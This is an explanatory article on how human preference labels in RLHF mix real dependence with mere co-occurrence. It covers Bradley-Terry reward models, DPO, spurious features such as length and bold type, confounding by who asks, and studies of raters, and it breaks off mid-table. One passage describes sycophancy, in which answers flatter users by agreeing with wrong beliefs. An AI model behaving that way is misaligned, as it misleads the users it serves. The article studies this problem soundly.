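# Separating what a preference depends on from what it merely co-occurs with in human feedback data

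## What does it mean for a preference to depend on something?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Usually, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and use them to train a model to give the kind of answer people choose. RLHF suits qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tact or judging how much explanation a question needs.

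However, raters' choices are weak evidence of what their preferences depend on. A rater may choose an answer because it serves the prompt well or because they generally like that style of writing. A feature may also appear in chosen answers only because good answers tend to have it, without influencing any rater. The dataset records all these cases the same way, so a model trained on it can learn to reward the wrong thing.

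A user asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk sets hard. One answer reads, "About ten to twelve minutes, then cool it in cold water." The other gives the same advice under a heading, in numbered steps, with the minutes in bold and a friendly line at the end. Both are correct, and the longer one adds nothing useful, but a rater picks it. We can't tell from this choice alone whether the length, the bold type or the friendliness mattered, or whether the rater would have picked the same answer if the user had asked for one sentence. We also can't tell whether a model should learn to answer that way.

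### From a choice to a score

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose. Interfaces often also ask how strong the preference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a neutral midpoint, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no midpoint, so raters must favor one answer. Even with the eight-point scale, developers kept only the direction of the preference for training. A rater who slightly preferred the formatted egg answer therefore produces the same label as one who found the short answer useless.

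The label is also purely relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Both egg answers are correct, but one is still recorded as "rejected". Raters also disagree with each other, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference test sets at 60 to 70 percent because of this disagreement. A language model now often does the judging instead of a person, which is cheaper, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

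From the labels, developers train a reward model, a model that scores an answer to a prompt. They usually start from a copy of a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. The standard link between these scores and people's choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it gives the probability that a rater chooses A:

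P(A over B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Suppose a reward model scores the long egg answer at 2 and the short one at 1. The formula gives e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 raters would choose the long answer. In training, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the short one. In the second case, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap between the two scores.

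Only the gap between the two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same choices, and lead to the same trained model, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Anything the prompt adds equally to both answers therefore cancels out, but a bonus for a feature that only one answer has does not, even if the bonus is the same for every prompt. If a reward model adds half a point for bold type everywhere, and only one of the egg answers uses bold type, the bonus changes the gap by the full half point.

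### From a score to a language model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If sixteen answers about eggs are all correct, a half-point bonus for bold type can easily determine which one the user receives.

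Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. It raises the average score of the model's answers, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with the size of the penalty set by a number β. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known solution to this problem: the ideal trained model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r / β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Small gaps in score can therefore become large differences in behaviour. If β is 0.1, a half-point bonus for bolding multiplies the odds of the bolded answer over the plain one by e⁵, or about 148. Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction.

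Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, bypasses the separate reward model by running this solution backwards. If the ideal model is a known function of the reward, then the reward is a known function of the ideal model:

r(x, A) = β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started as. The last term is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a penalty that involves only the language model's own probabilities. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, and developers have used it for many well-known models, though Lambert judges that its results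 are slightly worse. The choice of method changes little for the egg answers, because either way the training signal is a label that favours one of two correct answers, with no reason attached.

For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes what is left to preference tuning as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Style is therefore hard to dismiss as noise in preference labels, since it is much of what developers collect them for.

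Two benchmarks come up often in this research. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores a verified better answer above a worse one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, which estimates how often a language-model judge would prefer a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model if both were equally long.

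*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can find the one right answer among four, and they score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. It also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right ones. By the same standard, a reward model may give the two correct answers to the egg question somewhat different scores, but a wrong boiling time should lower the score far more than a missing heading. The analogy is loose, because the rainbow answers differ in content and the egg answers differ in style, but the idea that a good reward model should sometimes be close to indifferent applies to both.

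### Changing a feature and finding it there

A preference depends on a feature if editing the answer to change only that feature would change the choice. A feature co-occurs with a preference if it appears more often in the dataset's chosen answers than in its rejected ones, whether or not it affected the choice.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show that dependence and co-occurrence can each exist without the other. In a review such as "the pizza was amazing", the food is the topic and the adjective gives the verdict. Suppose that 40 percent of reviews praise pizza, 40 percent complain about sushi, 10 percent complain about pizza and 10 percent praise sushi. Then 80 percent of pizza reviews are positive, so a program that looks only for the word "pizza" will predict verdicts well on this dataset. Although the word co-occurs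 with praise, the verdict does not depend on it, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review leaves the verdict unchanged.

In the opposite, less familiar case, a verdict depends on a feature in every example but has no simple correlation with it. Suppose reviewers use negation half the time, so that positive reviews are split evenly between "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". The word "great" then appears as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, so counting it would not help predict the verdict. Yet swapping "great" for "disappointing" in any of these reviews flips the verdict.

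Preference data can show the first pattern on a large scale. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, note that if 80 percent of the chosen answers are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two quite different histories could produce that dataset. Perhaps the raters liked long answers. Or perhaps the longer answers usually covered more of what the user needed, and the raters chose them for their coverage without caring about length at all. The egg pair would tell these groups of raters apart, because its longer answer covers nothing extra. Raters who like length would pick it, and raters who care only about coverage would have no reason to pick either. (Whether labels on their own could ever reveal which history is the true one is a separate and harder question.)

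Under the second history, no rater's choice depended on length. A reward model trained on those choices can still come to rely on token counts, in which case its score depends on length and it will score the long egg answer higher. Interviewing the raters would not reveal this dependence, because it arose when the model was trained on their labels. A claim about dependence should therefore always specify whether it concerns the rater or the reward model.

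This definition has two difficulties. First, raters are not perfectly consistent, so the test should be whether the edit changes the probability of a choice over many judgments. Second, an editor usually can't change "that feature alone". Taking the bold type off the minutes changes nothing else, but removing the numbered steps also shortens the answer and changes its rhythm. Shortening an answer without removing any content is harder still. Researchers therefore use counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer made to differ in one attribute with the rest held as constant as possible. Much of the comparison's value depends on how constant the rest is.

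### Three distinctions that come apart

We can ask whether a feature affected the choice or only accompanied it, whether its effect varies with the prompt, and whether anyone would endorse its influence. People easily confuse these questions because their answers go together in the simplest cases. For example, a correct boiling time for an egg sways the rater, it is correct only for that question (the right time for a hard yolk is wrong for a soft one), and everyone is glad that it counts.

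An effect varies with the prompt if it changes when the request changes and both egg answers stay the same. Suppose a rater's fondness for tidy layout adds 0.5 points to the long answer under any prompt. Under the plain question nothing else separates the two answers, so the gap is 0.5 and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the long answer a 62 percent chance of being preferred. If the user adds "answer in one sentence" and the poor fit subtracts 2 points from the long answer, the gap becomes −1.5 and the chance falls to 18 percent. If the user instead wants a handout for a beginners' cooking class and the better fit adds 1 point, the gap is 1.5 and the chance rises to 82 percent. The constant 0.5 points are the prompt-free component of the preference, which depends only on the two answers, and the points that change with the request are the prompt-related component.

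*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this split to the reward itself. It treats each score as the sum of a term that is the same for a given answer under every prompt and a term that varies with the prompt. The sum alone does not determine how much belongs in each term, because a constant can always be moved from one to the other, so the method needs a further condition to fix the division. The egg example needed no such condition because its numbers were already divided.

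An influence on a choice is endorsed if the rater, or whoever is responsible for the model, would approve of it on reflection. No experiment on the answers can settle this. The rater and the developer may disagree, as when a rater defends a liking for friendly closing lines that the developer wants to get rid of. Raters may also disagree among themselves about what they are supposed to be judging. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether preference labels reflect genuine preferences at all. They point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable.

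If a rater picks whichever answer appears on the left, the choice depends on screen position, but neither the rater nor the developer would want a model to learn from that influence. Ghafouri and colleagues put variation that tracks presentation order or surface wording in this class. They also list signs of a genuine preference, including that it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded. These checks are useful, but a preference can pass them without the rater endorsing it, as could happen if bold type swayed a rater every day for a year.

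The answers to these questions cross in most of the ways one could ask for:

| Feature of the answer | Did it affect the choice? | Does its effect vary with the prompt? | Is the influence endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boiling time | Yes | Yes, a soft yolk needs another time | Yes |
| Agreement with the user's stated opinion | Often | Yes, the opinion is in the prompt | Often not |
| Clear grammar | Yes | Hardly | Usually |
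| Bold type on the minutes | It may | Little | Often not |
| Length, where longer answers are also more complete | Not necessarily, completeness may have done the work | Only if it has an effect | A reward for length itself would be a mistake |
| Length, where the prompt asks for one sentence | Yes, against the long answer | Yes | Yes |

A preference for answers that agree with the user depends directly on the prompt. Suppose the user writes that eggs surely need twenty minutes. An answer that goes along with this may please a rater, particularly one who already believed it. If the user had proposed ten minutes instead, the same answer would contradict the user and lose that advantage. Researchers call this effect sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with a user's beliefs, even when it makes the answer less truthful. Few people would endorse it once they saw it described. Lambert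 mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since an agreeable answer would flatter that person. The prompt's text would be the same with either judge, but the rater's identity would change. That identity is not part of the context, in the sense of the prompt and any earlier conversation, so it needs separate mention.

Unlike flattery, clear grammar has an influence that barely changes with the prompt, and most people would want to keep it. A muddled sentence about eggs is worse than a clear one under almost any request. Any method that searches for unwanted influences by looking for whatever stays constant across prompts will therefore flag grammar and miss flattery.

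Bold type can affect raters' choices whether or not they think it should. Suppose an experiment removes only the bold type from the long egg answer, and raters then choose that answer less often. This would prove that their preference depends on bold type, but not that bold type deserves to count. A rater who learned of the result might well be embarrassed by it. Someone else might fairly argue that bold cooking times are easy to find with wet hands and a pan on the stove, but that is a reason to endorse the preference, which the experiment doesn't test.

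### How the distinctions get merged

Much of the technical vocabulary combines two of these questions in a single word. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on some aspect of its input that an analyst thinks "shouldn't matter". The dependence is a causal fact about the model that one can test by editing the input, but whether that aspect should matter is the analyst's judgment. Eisenstein goes further and argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. It is therefore safer to call a feature spurious only relative to a stated standard, meaning that the feature predicts labels in the training data but by that standard should not determine the reward. Its counterpart is a core feature, which a given method assumes, rather than discovers,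 that the true preference depends on.

Work on reward models more often conflates whether people approve of a feature with whether its value depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues treat a label as the joint result of a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both answers, and a context-free artifact, which depends only on the answers. Their examples of artifacts include length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response". They then define the desired reward model as one that ignores the artifact. Mao and colleagues call a large prompt-free gap between two answers a sign of "prejudice" because the gap does not reflect the particular prompt. Clear grammar would be an artifact under the first definition and a prejudice under the second. These approaches may still work in practice if most of what a reward model learns regardless of the prompt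 is undesirable, since suppressing all of it would then remove a lot of padding and lose only a little good grammar. But the definitions give no reason to think that most of it is undesirable.

Length is the longest-documented example of this problem. AlpacaEval's original win rate was easy to raise by asking a model for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this with the GPT-4 model that served as the benchmark's baseline, and so scored 50 percent against itself. Its win rate was 22.9 percent when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible. They corrected for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then setting the length term to zero. The corrected win rates ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correction also brought the ranking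 of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. If the public's verdicts are a trustworthy standard, this is decent evidence that much of the reward for length on this benchmark was unwanted.

The correction treats any influence of length as undesirable, but a cook who asks for one sentence has a legitimate interest in length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is undefined for many queries. In its experiments, one model's corrected win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the length the instructions asked for, so some sensitivity to length had survived the correction. The paper instead proposes stating the desired length in the prompt. Once a user has asked for one sentence, the short egg answer is the better of the two,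 and both the rater and the developer can endorse its length as a reason to prefer it.

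## Can preference labels alone show what a rater responded to?

If longer answers usually win, the raters may have liked length itself or only the coverage that came with it. For some datasets, a few lines of algebra show why we can't tell which from the labels alone, however many we collect.

### Features that always move together

Liu and colleagues prove this for what they call the contextual signal and the context-free artifact. Let S be the first answer's advantage over the second in serving the prompt, and let A be its advantage in something prompt-free, such as length. Suppose the first answer's score exceeds the second's by

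bS + cA + d

where b and c measure how strongly raters respond to each advantage, and d is a constant, such as a lean toward whichever answer appears first. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this gap into a probability of choice. Raters respond to the artifact if c is anything other than zero.

Now suppose that A rises in lockstep with S across the whole dataset, so that A = kS + m for some positive k and some constant m. For raters who ignore the artifact, c is zero and the gap is bS + d. But since kS is the same thing as A − m,

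bS + d = (b − k)S + A + (d − m)

The right-hand side describes raters who respond to the artifact with strength 1 and respond less to the prompt. Both kinds of rater choose with the same probabilities on every pair in the dataset. Suppose b = 2, k = 1, both constants are zero, and S and A are both 0.5 for some pair. Raters who ignore length see a gap of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and raters who weight length and serving the prompt equally see a gap of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so both groups pick the first answer 73 percent of the time. Other strengths also give a gap of 1, even for raters who strongly prefer length (c = 5) and dislike answers that serve the prompt (b = −3).

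Liu and colleagues claim only that the two hypotheses are "not always distinguishable", and their proof uses the case of perfect correlation. If the correlation is very high but not perfect, a few pairs will contain a short answer with good coverage or a long one with poor coverage, and the labels on those pairs are informative. In a standard regression, the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. Compared with zero correlation, that means about 1.3 times as many labels at 0.5, 5 times as many at 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of a dataset where work-related prompts always draw formal answers, so the labels can't show how people would feel about informal ones.

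S and A can be perfectly correlated only because each pair of answers normally appears under a single prompt. If raters also judged the two egg answers under the instruction "answer in one sentence", S would change sign while A stayed the same. Ordinary preference data lacks such comparisons, and Liu and colleagues try to compensate during training by using prompts from other examples.

### Weights on core and spurious features

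Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, but Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that even a large dataset won't separate what a preference depends on from what merely co-occurs with it. They study a simplified form of DPO in which a list of numbers describes each answer. Some of the numbers are core features, which determine the answer's true quality, and the rest are spurious. The model's score is a weighted sum of all of them, and training adjusts the weights using only the differences between each chosen answer and the rejected one.

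In this example, coverage is the core feature and length is the spurious one. Let μ_c be the chosen answer's average advantage in coverage and μ_s its average advantage in length. Each feature is scaled so that its average squared difference is 1, and ρ is the correlation between the two differences. Swapping the two answers in a pair flips the sign of both differences and leaves their product unchanged, so ρ depends only on which answers the raters saw. μ_c and μ_s also depend on which answers the raters chose.

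At the start of training, each label pushes the weights in the direction of that pair's feature difference. The push weakens as the model gets better at predicting the label. As long as score gaps stay small, it weakens in proportion to the gap, and the weights settle where all the pushes cancel:

w_c + ρw_s = (2/β)μ_c

ρw_c + w_s = (2/β)μ_s

Here w_c and w_s are the weights that training adds to coverage and length, and β is the DPO setting that limits drift from the starting model. Multiplying the first equation by ρ and subtracting it from the second eliminates w_c and gives the weight on length:

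w_s = (2/β)(μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues call the part that comes from μ_s "mean bias" and the part that comes from ρμ_c "correlation leakage". The table gives the results for three values of μ_s when μ_c is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, with all weights in units of 2/β.

| Average length advantage of chosen answers (μ_s) | Mean bias | Leakage | Weight on length | Weight on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
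| 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

With these values, typical score gaps are between 1.2 and 1.4, which is a little large for the approximation. Moya and colleagues put the error in the predicted probability at under 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and under 0.12 for gaps up to 2.

When μ_s is 0.3, chosen answers are longer on average, but length gets no weight because its correlation with coverage fully accounts for the difference. When μ_s is zero, length gets a negative weight even though it doesn't co-occur with the preference. Answers with better coverage tend to be longer, so raters who ignored length would have chosen longer answers on average. Since they didn't, they must have tended to prefer the shorter answer when coverage was equal. Similarly, the word "great" in the restaurant reviews affected every verdict but didn't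 predict any of them.

The "leakage" term has a minus sign, so it lowers the weight on length when both the correlation and μ_c are positive, even though its name suggests that length gains credit from coverage. A positive weight on length must then come from an average length advantage larger than coverage can explain.

### Does unlimited data help?

Moya and colleagues prove that if either μ_s or ρ is non-zero, the spurious weight is also non-zero, even with unlimited data, unless the two terms cancel exactly, which happens for a vanishingly small share of possible values. They split a trained model's shortfall in deployment into two parts. One is estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. The other comes from the change in conditions between training and deployment, and more labels from the same source don't reduce it.

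When μ_s is 0.5 in training and falls to zero in deployment because length no longer accompanies good answers, this second part raises the average training penalty per label by about 0.13. If the association reverses instead, the increase is about 0.27. For comparison, a model that guesses at random has a penalty of 0.69. The penalty doesn't rise while the association holds, so a test on data from the same source would not reveal the problem.

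All of this depends on the spurious weight being non-zero, and exact cancellation is less rare than the word "generically" implies. Unrelated quantities would almost never cancel exactly, but μ_s and μ_c are related when raters ignore length. Suppose raters respond to coverage with a small weight w and ignore length entirely. The same approximation then gives μ_c = w/2 and μ_s = ρw/2, so μ_s equals ρμ_c whatever the correlation is, and the weight on length is zero. The 0.3 in the table is 0.5 × 0.6, which is the value that raters who ignore length would produce.

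The conclusion also holds without the approximation. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the model measures every core feature and combines them in the right way, then the average penalty is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the raters' real ones. A model with no weight on length can match them exactly, and no other set of weights can, provided length is not perfectly correlated with the core features. In a finite dataset, chance will still leave some weight on length. With weak preferences and a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.07 with 1,000 labels and 0.007 with 100,000 (in units of score gap), so more data helps in this case. The change in conditions is also harmless, because the raters follow the same rule in both places and the model has learned it.

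Training has to run long enough, however, because stopping early leaves some spurious weight on length. The first step raises each weight in proportion to its feature's average advantage, so the weight on length rises half as much as the weight on coverage when μ_s is 0.3 and μ_c is 0.6. In the simplified dynamics, the weight on length climbs to about 0.12 by the time the weight on coverage reaches 0.37, then falls toward zero as coverage accounts for more of the preferences.

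### When the spurious weight survives

The theorem matters only when something goes wrong, and experiments by Moya and colleagues show several ways this can happen.

Raters may respond to the spurious feature itself. The paper describes such features in two incompatible ways. Its formal assumption is that changing spurious features while holding core features fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. But the surrounding text calls a feature spurious "not because it cannot influence annotators" but because it should not determine what the model does later, and it mentions annotators who prefer longer answers of the same quality. If the formal assumption holds, raters' choices don't depend on length, and a fully informed model gives it no weight. But if raters do prefer longer answers, a positive weight on length accurately records their choices. More labels can't remove that weight, because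 it reflects a real influence on raters, even though the developer doesn't endorse it. One could reconcile the two descriptions by reading "human preferences" as what people would truly want and the labels as a distorted record of it, but then we can't detect the distortion from the labels alone.

In one experiment on linear models, simulated raters respond to both core and spurious features, and the trained model puts weight on both. In another, the raters respond only to core features, which are correlated with the spurious ones. The overall size of the spurious weights in that experiment overshoots the formula's prediction, then drifts downward, but is still above the prediction after training on 10,000 pairs. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score gaps that grew too large for the approximation to hold. The simplified dynamics would also produce a rise and fall, and any noise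 in the individual weights keeps their overall size above zero.

A more worrying possibility is that raters ignore the spurious feature but the model has only noisy measurements of what they do respond to. In the neural-network experiment, preferences follow a hidden quality score. Each core feature is that score plus random noise of equal size, so its correlation with quality is about 0.71, while the spurious features have a correlation of 0.9. The spurious features therefore predict quality better in training, and any good predictor would use them. Without countermeasures, the model's accuracy was only about 25 percent when the association was reversed, and it stayed at about that level with up to 128,000 training pairs. The hotel experiment, described in a later section, has a similar design because it computes each hotel's spurious details from the hotel's true value.

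In the two-feature example, a positive weight on length doesn't show that raters like long answers. When μ_s is 0.5, the weight is 0.27, but the same result could come from raters who care only about true coverage and nearly always pick the answer that has more of it. Suppose the model uses an imperfect measure of coverage that has a correlation of 0.77 with true coverage, and length has a correlation of 0.65 with true coverage. If measured coverage and length are otherwise unrelated, this gives μ_c = 0.6, ρ = 0.5 and μ_s = 0.5, the same three numbers as before. If the features also follow bell curves, the probability of a choice is almost the same for every pair of measured feature values. So even when the correlation between measured coverage and length is only 0.5, we can't use the labels to distinguish raters who like length from raters who never notice it.

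Real reward models are usually in this position, because nobody can list everything that makes an answer good, let alone measure it without error. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) names partly observed core features as one factor that can cause a model to learn the wrong reward, along with distracting features and complicated interactions among core features.

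The model may also combine features in the wrong way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length for an answer is usually somewhere in the middle, and that it differs between summaries and creative writing. A model whose score rises or falls linearly with length can't represent a best length. If medium-length answers have headings more often, the model will give weight to headings because they help it predict the preference for medium length, even if no rater cared about headings. Large neural networks can represent curves, so this matters less for them in principle, but they still have to learn the right curve from limited data.

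Finally, the spurious feature may carry information about the label that no core feature contains. In one linear simulation, Moya and colleagues use no raters and draw the differences between chosen and rejected answers directly from a distribution whose average is not zero. Because the spurious average is set by hand, there is no reason for it to equal the value that would cancel, so the theorem applies in full. Something similar may be happening in their test of deployment error. The listed settings make labels depend only on core features, with a correlation of 0.75 for the spurious ones, yet accuracy levels off just below chance once the spurious features change sign. If each spurious feature were only correlated with one core feature, even a model that gave it three-quarters of that core feature's weight would stay above chance after the change. The result suggests a more direct link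 between the spurious features and the labels.

An example in their appendix on reward models uses only three distinct comparisons. The spurious feature changes in just one of them, in perfect lockstep with one core feature. The labels determine the sum of the two features' weights, which is 0.1, but not how it divides between them. Training that starts from zero will give each feature 0.05, although the simulated raters gave the spurious feature no weight. This is the same ambiguity as in Liu and colleagues, and the theorem does not cover it because the theorem excludes perfect lockstep.

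*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested how such features affect language models. It compared 162 models trained on data with spurious patterns planted in either 10 or 90 percent of examples. In one set of questions about documents, for example, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. Accuracy often fell at 90 percent, but models trained with DPO on arithmetic problems held steady or improved slightly. This is mild evidence that models can still learn from a strong core signal when a spurious pattern is present. The tests measured only task accuracy, and a model could learn to favor answers with dates without getting more answers wrong.

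### Who asked, and why

So far we have assumed that raters are interchangeable. In practice, the people who write the prompts often judge the answers too, and what they want affects both the prompts and the judgments. What they want is therefore a confounder, meaning that it influences both which answers appear in the data and which ones win.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A model trained without information about who is asking can learn to favour jargon on niche questions, whoever asks them. Suppose experts write 90 percent of the niche questions and choose the technical answer 80 percent of the time, while other users choose it 20 percent of the time. Then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the labels on niche questions will favour the technical answer.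 If experts later write only 10 percent of such questions, users will choose the technical answer 26 percent of the time.

The user's aim is a confounder that changes how much a feature counts, rather than simply adding a bonus to one answer. This causes trouble because each kind of question in the data comes mostly from people with one kind of aim.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions under which observed choice rates can be read as effects of the answers themselves. The two main ones are that nothing unobserved influences both which texts a person sees and which they prefer, and that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. Assigning prompts to raters at random would meet the first condition, while letting users rate answers to their own questions can easily violate it. Whole texts can't meet the second, because nearly all possible answers never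 occur, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require that every combination of underlying features can occur. Random assignment can show that people prefer one whole answer to another, but not which of the answer's features caused the preference.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to correct for confounders that the dataset records. One of their datasets, HH-RLHF, had people either seek help from a model or try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the instructions for judging differed accordingly. The other takes its labels from votes in 18 Reddit communities, each with its own topics and its own idea of a good answer. Their correction uses a standard formula from causal inference known as backdoor adjustment:

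P(A wins if we show this prompt and pair) = sum over u of P(A wins | prompt, pair, u) × P(u)

Here u is the confounder, such as the community. The formula weights each community by its overall share rather than by its share among people who ask this kind of question. In the medical example, weighting experts at 10 percent changes the figure from a misleading 74 percent to the correct 26 percent.

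The formula is sound if the data record every confounder and show how each group judges each kind of prompt, but both conditions are hard to meet. Le and colleagues acknowledge the first as a limitation. HH-RLHF doesn't meet the second, since nobody in it judges a poem about friendship under instructions to look for harm. To fill this gap, Le and colleagues' training procedure inserts randomly drawn values of u into each prompt and keeps the recorded winner the same. This is questionable because a vote from the anthropology community can then count as if the academic-advice community had cast it too. The model learns to give the same verdict whatever the community, but the formula depends on how the communities' verdicts differ.

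The results don't settle whether the method removes confounding. Accuracy at predicting held-out labels rose from about 59 to 64 percent on the Reddit data for two of the three models, with smaller gains on HH-RLHF. But held-out labels from the same source contain the same confounding, so there is no reason to expect that removing it would make a model predict them better. The reported accuracies are also all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a margin of about three points on each figure. When another language model judged the outputs, the method beat DPO by at most about two points, and it did slightly worse than DPO for the largest model on HH-RLHF.

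Researchers also have to choose which preference to estimate. Averaging over users' aims gives the preference of an average user, and Le and colleagues weight the two HH-RLHF modes equally. With equal weights, the estimate in the medical example is 50 percent, which suits neither experts nor other users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for also estimating preferences separately for each group. If a user's aim is a legitimate reason to answer differently, a model should have that information and use it.

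### What could break the ambiguity

A developer can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that length never affects preferences, or that a short list of measured features covers everything raters care about. The remaining weights then have a single solution. The labels can't test such an assumption, though, so how far to trust the solution depends on the reasons for the assumption.

Comparing data from several sources can partly separate explanations that fit a single source equally well. In the earlier case, length has a weight of 0.27, either because raters like it or because it stands in for coverage that the model measures poorly. Suppose a second forum has the same standards, but its longer answers tend to ramble, so that the correlation between length and measured coverage is −0.2. If raters like length, its weight will still be 0.27 there. If length is only a stand-in for coverage, its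 weight will fall to about −0.08. This test requires raters to judge by the same standards in both places, which is doubtful for something like the Reddit communities.

Interventions need fewer assumptions of this kind. Assigning prompts to raters at random breaks the link between who asks and who judges. Showing the same two answers under a different prompt separates features that suit the prompt from features people like whatever the prompt is. Changing an answer's length without changing its coverage rules out coverage as an explanation for any remaining preference. Le and colleagues note that such interventions are generally infeasible once a fixed process has produced the data, as with an archive of old labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend building them into data collection from the start, which a developer who commissions new labels can do. However, an edit can only test a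 feature that somebody has thought of changing.

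## What do studies of human raters find behind their choices?

Some studies of raters use regression to find which features of an answer predict the verdict, but this can show only co-occurrence. Others test for dependence by varying something, such as the tone of an answer or the question raters are asked. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) uses both methods, and later regression studies borrowed from its list of criteria.

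### Errors and overall scores

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or stating something false. A different group scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Keeping the groups separate helped, because a checklist seems to change how people score. When the error markers also gave overall scores, those scores were more closely associated with almost every kind of error.

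The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the error marks and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals had the largest negative weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller weights. Harmful content and poor grammar had no weight, but they occurred in under 1 percent of texts, so we can conclude little about whether raters mind them.

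These weights show co-occurrence, since nobody added an error to a text to see whether its score would fall. The small weight on factual errors is also ambiguous, because raters can't penalise an error they haven't noticed. Suppose scorers deduct a full point for each factual error they notice, but notice only one in five. A text with an error then loses 0.2 points on average, and the regression gives factual errors a small weight even though these raters care about them a great deal. (The weight would be larger if the two groups tended to notice the same errors.)

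The study also included an experiment in which one of the two texts in some pairs was the same model's response to a different request. Raters scored the mismatched text lower more than 97 percent of the time, so they were clearly reading the prompts. They correctly marked it as off topic more often, but they also marked it as false and self-contradictory more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters' marks for factual errors therefore depend partly on whether the answer fits the prompt, perhaps because of a halo effect, in which a poor general impression lowers separate ratings.

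### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 texts using hidden instructions about style. The model was instructed to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline had no style instruction. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 of the texts for each error type. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

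| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
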